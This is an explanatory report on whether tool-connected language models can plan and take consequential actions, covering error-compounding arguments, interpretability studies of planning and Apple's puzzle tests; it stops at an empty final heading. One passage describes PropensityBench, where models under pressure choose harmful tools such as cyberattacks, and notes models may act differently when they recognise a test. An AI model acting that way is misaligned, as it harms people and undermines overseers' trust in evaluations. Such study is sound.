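# Whether language models can take consequential actions, and what their refusals in chat show

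## What the question means and the terms it needs

Language models, the computer programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. Companies also connect them to software that can run programs, spend money, send messages or operate equipment. Engineers, armies and regulators now have to judge whether a language model connected in this way could do serious harm. People often give two arguments for answering no. The first is that a language model only predicts text, and predicting text is not acting. The second comes from people who have asked a chat assistant for help with something dangerous, seen it decline, and concluded that it would not, or could not, do such a thing.

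In this report, an action is consequential if it changes something outside the conversation and the change is hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a database, making a payment or firing a weapon. The first argument is about what a language model could do at all. The second relies on behaviour in one setting being a sign of behaviour in every setting.

### From predicting text to answering questions

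A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. The network consists of layers of simple processing units. The connections between units have strengths, called weights, which together determine the output for each input. Text enters as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the weights to make the token that came next in a real document more probable. It does this by reducing the sum, over the document, of −log p(next token | preceding tokens), which is small when the model gave a high probability to each token that followed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.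 To write text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as in an exam paper. Further training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on selected examples, such as well-conducted dialogues. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people evaluate the model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, and much of the tendency to refuse comes from this later training.

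Developers can also let an automatic check supply the reward, for instance by testing whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They use this method to make reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the chain of thought with a riddle about something dark in the morning, which lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "a sugar cube" and then interprets each line to fit that answer. A reasoning model tests a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle against the clues and chooses the coffee bean.

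The claim that a language model "only predicts text" is accurate about pre-training but incomplete about the models people use, which were later trained with rewards for outputs that pleased an evaluator or passed a check. The claim is still true of the output, since even a reasoning model produces one token after another. Researchers disagree about whether such a process can amount to planning, but whether it can carry out an action, such as closing a valve, is a much easier question.

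### How text becomes action

Suppose a language model produces the text "close valve 3". In a chat window, a person reads the words and no valve moves. Now suppose a program receives the same text, finds it on its list of commands and signals a motor on the third valve of a garden irrigation system. The valve shuts and the tomatoes get no water. The model's output is the same in both cases, and only what receives it differs. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which describes a framework for training such systems, defines a single run of a model as a stateless mapping from an input to an output. That mapping does not determine whether the output goes to a screen or a motor.

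Real systems usually rely on tool calls rather than free-form sentences. Tool calls are structured outputs that make outside software do something. For example, the output might name a tool, "close_valve", and give it the value 3. The software around the model, called scaffolding or a harness, lists the available tools in the model's text input, searches the output for tool calls and runs them. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that the harness runs these calls within the permissions the user has granted, usually on a different computer from the model, which sits in a provider's data centre. Those permissions strongly affect what the model can do. One harness may require the gardener to approve every call, which is known as having a human in the loop. Another may allow the model to read the flow meters but not to operate the valves, and a third may run every call.

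An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, see the result and act again. After valve 3 closes, for example, the harness adds a line such as "valve 3 closed, flow 0 litres per minute" to the text and runs the model on the longer text. The model retains nothing between runs, so the harness must supply any earlier information again. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised agents on company computers, counts software as an agent if it connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its environment. A commercial coding assistant meets this definition, and so does a script of a few dozen lines. Turning a chat model into an agent can therefore take little code, and someone other than the model's developer can do it.

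*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes tools ranging from a calculator to an entire desktop computer, and includes robots and messaging among the things an agent may operate. In older work on AI, "agent" means anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, including a thermostat. People now mostly use the word for systems in which the model's output determines what happens next and in what order. Engineers call a system a workflow if a programmer has fixed the sequence in advance.

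The valve example refutes one version of the first argument by showing that we can't conclude a system doesn't act just because its output is text. The output of an agent that empties a bank account is text too. The example doesn't show how reliably a model would name the right valve at the right moment, or whether it would produce the same words in both settings. The harness adds descriptions of tools to the input, which can change the output, and only experiments can determine how much that matters. A person can also connect the model to the valve in place of the motor, as when an operator reads "close valve 3" in a chat window and turns the wheel without a second thought.

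### Capability, propensity and safeguard

A capability is what a model can do when someone sets it up to perform as well as possible. A propensity is what a model tends to do in a given setting. A safeguard is anything that makes harmful use less likely, including refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, limits on access, and monitoring.

A system can have any one of these without the others. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) imagine a program that can find the best allocation of staff to tasks but regularly fails to because it has a bias about age or gender. They also imagine a system with excellent communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which would be less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skills suggest. Now suppose the irrigation agent can operate every valve and tends to close them far too readily,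 but a safeguard in its harness makes it wait for the gardener's approval. If someone switches off the approval step, the plants are at risk, even though the model's capability and propensity haven't changed. A much weaker model that cannot produce a valid tool call would leave the plants alone even without a safeguard.

Capabilities and propensities also need different measurements, because more of a capability is better, while a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. For capabilities, a standard formula from educational testing gives the probability of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is the steepness of the curve, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that its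 peak equals 1. Success is then likely only when the propensity θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. One of their test items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500, with expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system chooses the 1% chance of $500 and a timid one chooses the certain $10, so both miss the option with the highest expected value even if they can calculate it.

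The definition of propensity needs the words "in a given setting" because a model's tendencies may change with its instructions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a procedure that uses standing instructions to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3 before scoring its answers. If a paragraph of instructions can shift a tendency, then a measurement of that tendency describes the model under those instructions.

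*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the European Union's code for developers of the most advanced models, adds a further category, affordances, meaning what a model's situation makes available to it. It lists affordances as a source of risk alongside capabilities and propensities. It counts the ability to control physical systems as a capability, and it counts access to those systems, including critical infrastructure, as an affordance, along with the level of human oversight. A model could therefore have access to a physical system but very little skill at controlling it, which is not obviously safer than having the skill without the access.

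A refusal in chat is evidence about a model's propensity in that setting, and often a sign that a safeguard worked there. It is poor evidence about capability. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* treats refusals as a source of error in capability tests because they can make a model look less able than it is. It asks developers to fund the work of finding and fixing them, and to give testers access to the version with the fewest safety measures. These provisions are meant to prevent testers from mistaking a refusal for proof that the model could not have helped. It is more reasonable to conclude that the model would not help in that setting.

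### Reasoning and planning

"Reasoning" and "planning" can be defined by what a system must do. A system reasons if it links steps so that earlier ones support later ones and together they lead to an answer. It plans if it chooses steps because they lead towards a goal, and revises them when one fails. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) similarly defines an agent by a loop of perceiving, keeping track of the situation, deciding, acting and adapting to the result. A single model call lacks that loop, as does a fixed script that runs the same steps whatever the results.

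In the garden example, the goal is to stop water from reaching a flooded bed. A script closes valve 3 and ends. If the flow meter still shows water moving, a planning system has to respond, for example by consulting the pipe layout, finding a second supply and closing valve 5. Experimenters can therefore test for planning by blocking a step and seeing whether the next steps change in a way that serves the goal. A chain of thought that merely sounds like planning does not pass this test. Chains of thought can be irrelevant or repetitive, as Bengio and colleagues note, and an answer need not depend on the text before it.

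Some philosophers hold that a reasoner must also grasp what its words mean, or hold beliefs and respond to reasons as reasons, so a system that merely produces the right sequence of steps does not qualify. This stricter sense may well matter for whether anyone can blame a machine, but it matters less for whether the machine can do damage, since the state of the flower bed depends on which valves closed. It does bear on harm in one way, because a system without understanding might fail as soon as circumstances become unfamiliar. Tests can check whether this happens.

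### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical work can use proofs and idealised models to show that a certain kind of network cannot compute something, or that a training objective is compatible with planning. These conclusions depend on their assumptions, which may include unlimited precision or an answer in a single pass. A limit on single-pass answers may not apply to a model that writes a chain of thought or calls a calculator. A proof that networks of some type *can* plan also does not establish whether a particular trained model has learned to.

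Researchers can also record the activity of a model's units while it works. If they can predict a future step from that activity, the activity contains information about the step. If they alter the activity and the output changes accordingly, the model was using that information. Such work identifies a mechanism on the inputs studied, but learning how often the mechanism operates in ordinary use requires other evidence.

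In a controlled test, experimenters vary one factor, such as whether the model has tools, and hold most others fixed. Success demonstrates a capability, at least if the model has not seen the answers in training. Failure is weaker evidence that the capability is missing, because results depend on the particular examples and prompts. Bengio and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to prove with confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous. They also describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better in tests than in practical work. Test results can therefore understate or overstate what a system can do. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* calls for both internal validity (the result is accurate for the test setting) and external validity (it is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere).

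Simulations let researchers watch choices that nobody would permit in reality. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) give a model a safe and a harmful imitation tool for each of several tasks, such as cyberattacks. They tell the model that both tools achieve the same result and warn it against the harmful one. The safe tool then returns errors, while messages put the model under time, financial or similar pressure. Both tools are equally easy to call, so the choice reflects propensity much more than skill. Even a model that could never carry out the attack unaided can show a tendency to choose it. The test measures what a model does when the permitted route is blocked, not how often it would misbehave in ordinary use. A model may also behave differently if it can tell from its input that the situation is artificial.

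A case report describes something that happened outside a test. One well-documented case is enough to disprove the claim that something never happens. It can't show how often the thing happens, because nobody counts the times it doesn't. Its value depends on logs that show which output triggered which action, what permissions the harness had, and who approved what. Companies and victims both have reasons to describe events in ways that favor them.

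Records of use, such as contracts, official statements and operators' accounts, show that an organisation has given a model a role, but they rarely show how well the model performs it. In military and industrial settings, they also tend to omit whether the model's output goes to an analyst's screen or straight to a machine, which is the deciding detail in the valve example.

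## Whether predicting text rules out planning

A language model connected to a valve can close it. But most serious harm takes a series of actions in which each step prepares for the next, and a system that can produce one useful command may be unable to produce ten that work in sequence. Critics who say that language models only predict text make their best arguments about this kind of planning. They argue that training on text leaves out something planning needs, or that small errors ruin any long sequence.

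### The case that it does

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning". It argues that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that the model never has access to the meanings because its training data contain only the forms. It concludes that the model generates text without communicative intent or a model of the world. The paper is about language rather than planning, but its conclusion also applies to planning, because a system needs some model of the world to choose an action for its effects.

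Fluent output doesn't count against this view, because readers supply the coherence themselves. People interpret what others say by guessing at the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and they do the same with text that has no author. Bender and colleagues also point to models that passed tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions. Their paper discusses systems such as BERT and GPT-3, and it came out more than a year before ChatGPT.

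The argument about errors comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who then also worked at Meta. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible texts as a branching tree in which only some paths are correct answers. Let e be the probability that any one token leaves the correct part of the tree. The first token stays inside it with probability 1 − e. If the second token has the same chance, whatever happened at the first, then both stay inside with probability (1 − e)². For n tokens,

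P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

With an error rate of 1%, the chance of success over 100 tokens is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. At 1,000 tokens it is about 0.00004. The chance halves roughly every ln 2/e tokens, where e is the error rate. That is 69 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%, so a more accurate model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. The same formula applies to the steps of a task. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide. On another slide, he separately objected that these models perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output and therefore "do not really plan".

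He gave that lecture before companies released the first reasoning models, but he has continued to make the argument. The trade publication PPC Land reported that he presented it again in September 2025, with the words "assuming independence of errors" added to the formula.

### What the error formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired.

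A constant error rate is implausible for text. Many tokens only finish a word or supply grammar, and a competent model almost never gets them wrong. Suppose 95 of 100 tokens are like this, and the other five are real choices with a 1% error rate each. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.99^5, or about 0.95, compared with 0.37 under the original formula.

As for independence, Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun himself called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. One can do without it. The probability that a run contains no errors is exactly

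P = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ),

where hᵢ is the chance of an error at step i, given that every earlier step was right. This product shrinks exponentially if the hᵢ stay above some fixed level, but they need not. Imagine that one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step, perhaps because the model misread the task at the start, while the other 99 contain no mistakes. The average error rate per step is still 1%, yet 99% of runs succeed at any length.

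The assumption about repair matters most. Suppose a system makes errors at 1% of steps and corrects nine in ten of them in time. The rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1%, and the probability of completing 100 steps successfully is 0.999^100, or about 0.90. That probability still declines as runs get longer, reaching 0.37 at 1,000 steps, but correction lets the system run ten times as many steps at a given reliability.

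Miranda suggests a model with a different long-run behaviour. In it a run is either on track or off track. It leaves the track with probability e at each step, and once off, it returns with probability r at each step. The chance of being on track after n steps is

r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] · (1 − e − r)^n.

The second term approaches zero as n grows, and the first does not depend on n. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the chance settles at about 0.91. Miranda proposes to check which formula fits real systems, especially ones that pair a model with a verifier such as Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. His essay reports no results. The algebra on both sides therefore shows only what would happen under each set of assumptions, and deciding between them requires measurements of long tasks.

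Whether anyone can repair an error also depends on what the error has changed outside the model. A coding agent can rewrite a program that fails its tests, but nobody can reverse a payment once the recipient has withdrawn the cash, and a deleted database can be restored only if someone kept a copy. For actions like these, LeCun's assumption is correct once the harness runs the tool call, so any correction has to come earlier, while the step is still text. His argument is therefore stronger for consequential actions than for essays or computer code. But it is about how long a run lasts before it goes wrong, and a run can go wrong while following a plan.

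### What a training objective leaves open

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that because developers pre-train language models to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all the models do. The argument ignores later training, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of the system. Other philosophers have compared the case to natural selection. Selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and it has produced eyes, but nobody could work out how eyes function from that criterion.

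Predicting text might even favour looking ahead. For example, suppose a sentence about a woman who audits company books has reached the words "she works as". The next token could be "a" or "an", depending on whether the word after it will be "bookkeeper" or "accountant". A network that already represents the coming noun will assign better probabilities to the article, and training on prediction rewards that. We have to examine a network to find out whether it learns to do this or relies on cruder regularities.

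Othello-GPT is a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) trained only on transcripts of moves from the board game Othello, without a picture of the board or a statement of the rules. Millière and Buckner recount that researchers could still read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to flip one square, the network's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. Training on form alone was therefore enough for this network to acquire and use an internal map of the board, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Bender and colleagues' argument.

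The result has two weaknesses as evidence about planning. Later work found that Othello-GPT relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb, not on one consistent representation. There is also no sign that it plays out future moves to find a winning line, though Millière and Buckner cite a study of a chess-playing transformer that learned to look several moves ahead. Board games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and researchers still dispute whether ordinary language models represent the real world in the same sense.

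Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to dismissing models as "just next-token predictors", a habit they call "Justaism". They argue that people who do this rarely specify which critical capacity the models lack, or show that they lack it. This objection shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question, and the same demand applies to anyone who credits a model with planning. LeCun does meet it, because his claims about error rates and computational steps are specific enough to be tested.

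### Written steps as computation

LeCun's objection about computational steps is true of a single token, because a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question. Some problems seem to require a chain of operations that grows with the input. Suppose a coin lies under one of five cups and someone reads out a list of swaps. Following the coin through a list twice as long takes twice as many steps. A network with 80 layers that must answer immediately has only 80 stages of processing for a list of any length.

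If the model instead uses a chain of thought, it writes the coin's position after the first swap, and that text becomes part of the input for the next run. After T written tokens, the computation can have passed through up to 80 × T layers in sequence, with the text serving as memory between runs. The constant amount of computation per token therefore doesn't limit the total for an answer, because the model can write more tokens.

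Merrill and Sabharwal made the point precise in 2024, in work that Millière and Buckner cite. They analysed idealised transformers whose numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. Without intermediate text, these transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. When the number of intermediate tokens can grow as a polynomial in the input length, they can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Computer scientists believe that P is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

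The theorem refutes the claim that the architecture rules out multi-step computation, because it proves that suitable weights exist. It doesn't prove that training finds them, or that a given chain of thought performs the computation it appears to perform. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who describes what language models do as "approximate retrieval", is among those who doubt the latter.

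### Rewarding outcomes

When developers let a check supply the reward, as they do for reasoning models, they maximise something other than the probability of the next token in a document:

J = E[R(y)],

where y is an entire output that the model itself generated, R(y) is its reward, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not, and E denotes the average over many outputs. A standard method estimates the direction of improvement as the average of R(y) · ∇ log p(y), where ∇ log p(y) is the change in the weights that would make y more likely. Every token in a successful output becomes more probable, including tokens that were unlikely at first, and unsuccessful outputs get no such support.

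Suppose a base model answers a trick question with a popular misconception 60% of the time and with the correct derivation 2% of the time. Those rates may be good predictions, because they match what people write. Training on outcomes, which rewards correct answers, still shifts probability towards the derivation. After that, "likely text" is no longer a good description of what the model was trained to produce.

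Training on outcomes can also help a model learn to recover from its mistakes. The compounding of errors resembles a known problem with learning by imitation, in which a system that has only seen correct behaviour gets no practice at recovering from its own errors. A model trained on outcomes generates its own attempts, including mistakes. If it notices a mistake and still reaches the right answer, training rewards the recovery too. However, this training can't reinforce a solution that the model never produces, and it rewards a right answer reached by luck or a shortcut as much as one reached by a sound method.

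### A rhyme chosen in advance

These replies show that a text predictor could plan. The best-known evidence that one does, though only over a line of verse, is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic.

Single units in a network rarely correspond to anything a person can name, so the team trained a second set of components, called features, to reproduce the network's internal computations in a more readable form. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or the word "rabbit". The researchers could trace how features affected one another and the output, and could turn a feature up or down inside the original model to see how the text it produced changed.

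For the rhyming test, researchers gave the model a line about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". As Anthropic points out in a plain-language account of the study, the second line had to rhyme with the first and make sense after it. A model could improvise, writing sensible words until the line was nearly over and only then searching for a rhyme. In that case, nothing related to rabbits would need to appear in its internal activity until near the end of the line.

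The researchers instead found that features for "rabbit" and for another possible rhyme, "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The features might have been active without affecting the writing, so the researchers tested this by altering them. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line, about hunger being a powerful habit. When they put in features for "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Doing the same elsewhere in the text did not change how the line ended.

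The best evidence of planning here is that the target word changed the middle of the line as well as the end. With "rabbit" as the target, the model compared the hunger to something starving. With "habit" as the target, it called the hunger powerful, which suits a habit. This comes close to the blocked-step test for planning described earlier. The substitution worked on most but not all of the poems the team tried, and the team did not find a planned word in every poem.

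*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025) examines how common this is. It uses a strict standard, under which a model plans only if an internal representation helps to cause both the planned word and the earlier words that lead up to it. Some models met this standard in simple cases. They had features for a coming word such as "accountant" that caused them to write "an", and removing those features changed the output. When writing rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even large ones "seldom plan far ahead". Steering models towards a planned word elicited some planning, and more of it in larger models.

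*What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and reports circuits similar to those in Haiku. It also draws on an older kind of evidence that doesn't require access to a model's internals. When researchers bias a prompt towards a wrong answer, models often write an explanation that leads up to that answer. The wrong answer must have influenced the explanation before the answer appeared in the text.

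Together, these studies make it hard to argue that language models produce each word without regard to what comes later. They give much stronger evidence of planning a dozen words ahead than of planning a week's work. An agent that runs for hours probably relies much more on plans it writes down and rereads than on anything it represents internally during a single forward pass.

### Inferences that never reach the page

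Lindsey and colleagues also traced a factual inference. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The researchers found that features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a learned association between Dallas and Austin can't explain the new answer. There was also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that retrieval and inference can both contribute to the same reply.

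Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a more general mechanism behind such silent steps. They used the Jacobian lens, named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. The lens identifies internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. The team call these patterns collectively the J-space.

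The J-space resembles what neuroscientists call a global workspace, a small part of the brain's activity that is available for speech, deliberate control and flexible reasoning while most processing goes on without it. According to the study, a model can report what is in the J-space, hold something there when asked, and use it for the intermediate steps of a problem. Many processes can draw on the same content. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to produce the country's capital, currency or continent.

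In the most informative experiment, the team prevented Claude from using the J-space. The model still conversed normally, with correct grammar and simple facts, but it lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions. Fluent speech and multi-step inference therefore depend on partly separate machinery. This supports one part of Bender and colleagues' warning, since a model can sound normal without the machinery for harder thinking. But it contradicts the other part, because the intact model has that machinery and relies on it for harder tasks.

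Dehaene and Naccache (2026), the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, discuss the comparison in detail in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* and place the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. Anthropic invited their commentary, and they wrote it after several rounds of exchange with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, while the company was still revising its report partly in response to their questions. It is therefore not an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the technique on a model whose weights anyone can download. It adds that the findings do not establish whether Claude has subjective experiences, a question that need not be settled to determine whether it plans.

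This work covers a narrow range. Lindsey and colleagues obtained a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were short. Their features approximate the network's computation and leave part of it unexplained, so they may have missed some steps. The published examples are also ones where the method worked. In both studies, a developer examined its own models, with access that outsiders lack and a commercial interest in how capable and well understood those models appear. The interventions make the central examples more credible than a description of activity would, because a skeptic has to explain why changing "Texas" to "California" changes the answer accordingly. But they can't show how much of a model's ordinary work proceeds this way.

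### What depends on the word "reasoning"

Millière and Buckner describe how philosophers disagree about how much reasoning requires. On Paul Boghossian's account, a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion, which seems to require beliefs that a language model may not have. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require only transitions between sentence-like representations that follow logical rules, and the reasoner need not reflect on them. Buckner's earlier work sets a lower standard that animals can meet, requiring flexible procedures that operate on representations, which need not resemble sentences. Millière and Buckner judge the case for reasoning in language models tenuous on the demanding accounts and increasingly suggestive on the less demanding ones.

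Harm can follow whichever account is right. Bender and colleagues give the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. The software didn't need to understand either phrase for its error to lead to his arrest. They wrote their paper to warn about the dangers of language models, so people who cite it to show that a mere parrot must be harmless are drawing the opposite conclusion.

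Reliability more likely depends on the kind of process the model uses. Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A content-specific process links particular inputs to particular outputs, as when "Curiosity killed the" leads to "cat". A process that isn't content-specific applies one procedure to any content, as a rule of logic does. Only the second kind can be trusted with material unlike anything in the training data. There is evidence that transformers can learn such procedures. One network, trained to trace the values of variables through short programs, began with shallow shortcuts but ended with a mechanism that worked for any variables. Models trained on ordinary text seem less consistent. Researchers found a general circuit for syllogisms in language models, but the models' stored knowledge of the world could override it when most people would disbelieve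 the logical conclusion.

The error formula shows how much this might lower an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent's uncorrected error rate is 0.1% on familiar steps and 5% on unfamiliar ones. It would complete a task of 100 familiar steps about 90% of the time. If ten of those steps were unfamiliar, it would succeed only about 55% of the time (0.999^90 × 0.95^10). An agent could therefore look dependable for months and do much worse in the first emergency, when more of the steps are new to it.

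Poor reliability gives limited protection against harm. If an attacker needs only one success and loses little by failing, as in many attempts to break into a computer, they can run the agent again. An agent that succeeds at a task 37% of the time has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. When an agent controls equipment for a legitimate purpose, a failed run may itself cause an accident.

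## What tests of reasoning and planning find

Researchers can make a puzzle with fixed rules longer without changing its logic, and a program can check every step of the answer. Several teams have used such puzzles to find out where and why language models stop being reliable. Apple published the best-known test in June 2025, and many readers took it as proof that reasoning models do not reason.

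### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

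The team raised the difficulty by adding disks, checkers, pairs or blocks. The shortest Hanoi solution with n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The shortest solution with n checkers of each colour has (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, had to write out every move without tools. A simulator checked the list, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

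As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models' accuracy declined slowly and then fell to almost zero. The fall came at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi and at three pairs in River Crossing, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. Models without a chain of thought did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models had an advantage only at medium difficulty. Near the point where their accuracy fell, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

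The models' mistakes suggest that they were not following a method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 without an illegal move when the puzzle had 10 disks, but made one before move 50 when it had 12. The same recursive procedure solves both puzzles, so a solver following it should get about equally far in each.

The team then put a procedure for solving the puzzle into the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. This is surprising for the Tower of Hanoi, because the procedure determines every move and following it should take much less work than discovering it. The same test on Checker Jumping is weaker evidence, because the procedure in that prompt is a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has most of the work to do.

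### What the objections leave standing

Critics objected that the models had reached their output limits. Fifteen disks require 32,767 moves, and one critic quoted by VentureBeat calculated that no model could print a solution for more than 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues removed sizes above 12 disks from a revised version of their paper, but replied that the models had started to fail on puzzles of 100 to 200 moves, well within the limit, and that with eight disks the first wrong move came after only 40 or 50 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a separate Hanoi test with up to eight disks, where no output reached the 30,000-token limit. Output limits therefore explain failures on the largest towers but not the collapse at eight disks.

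Another objection, that the original paper had counted impossible puzzles as failures, was correct. Under the rules, a boat for three people cannot take six or more pairs across. The revised version leaves these cases out and notes that accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a widely shared rebuttal by Alex Lawsen and the model Claude Opus 4, asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy. VentureBeat presented the paper as a serious reply, but Lawsen later said it was a joke and full of errors, according to The Decoder. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made a similar point seriously. He argued that a language model with a code interpreter can solve these puzzles, and asked why anyone should judge the model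 without one.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that a teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. That is a fair reply if the question is how a model reasons, but Chan's point matters more for judging what damage a system could do, since an attacker who uses an agent will let it keep its tools.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request where the last one ended. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

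In River Crossing, Gemini solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that held four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work. Length alone didn't make this puzzle hard, so Apple's results on it are weak evidence about long plans in general.

### Why long exact tasks go wrong

Even allowing for these corrections, the models of 2025 made mistakes when they carried out long, exact procedures by writing out each step. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a limit on reasoning, but there is a less dramatic explanation.

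Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that a network which knows the right procedure still applies it with slight imprecision. At each step it has to pick out a few relevant tokens from many similar ones. Small errors in doing so add up along the text, and the network writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. From this they derive a formula for accuracy a on a task of length c:

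a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of wrong directions in which the output can drift. The function γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity. When q = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 11% at length 300. On a graph, accuracy seems to collapse suddenly, although the noise rate is constant.

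The pair tested the formula on eight kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted the results well on most of the tasks and failed completely on one. They also report that the simpler formula (1 − r)^n, which has the same form as LeCun's argument about compounding errors, does not fit the data well. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models.

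This account agrees with one of Apple's own checks. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always write the most probable token, it still collapsed at eight disks, so unlucky random draws were not the main cause. The account's good fit to the accuracy figures shows that we can't infer from a steep drop that the network isn't following a procedure, but it doesn't prove that the network is following one.

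### Whether newer models still fail

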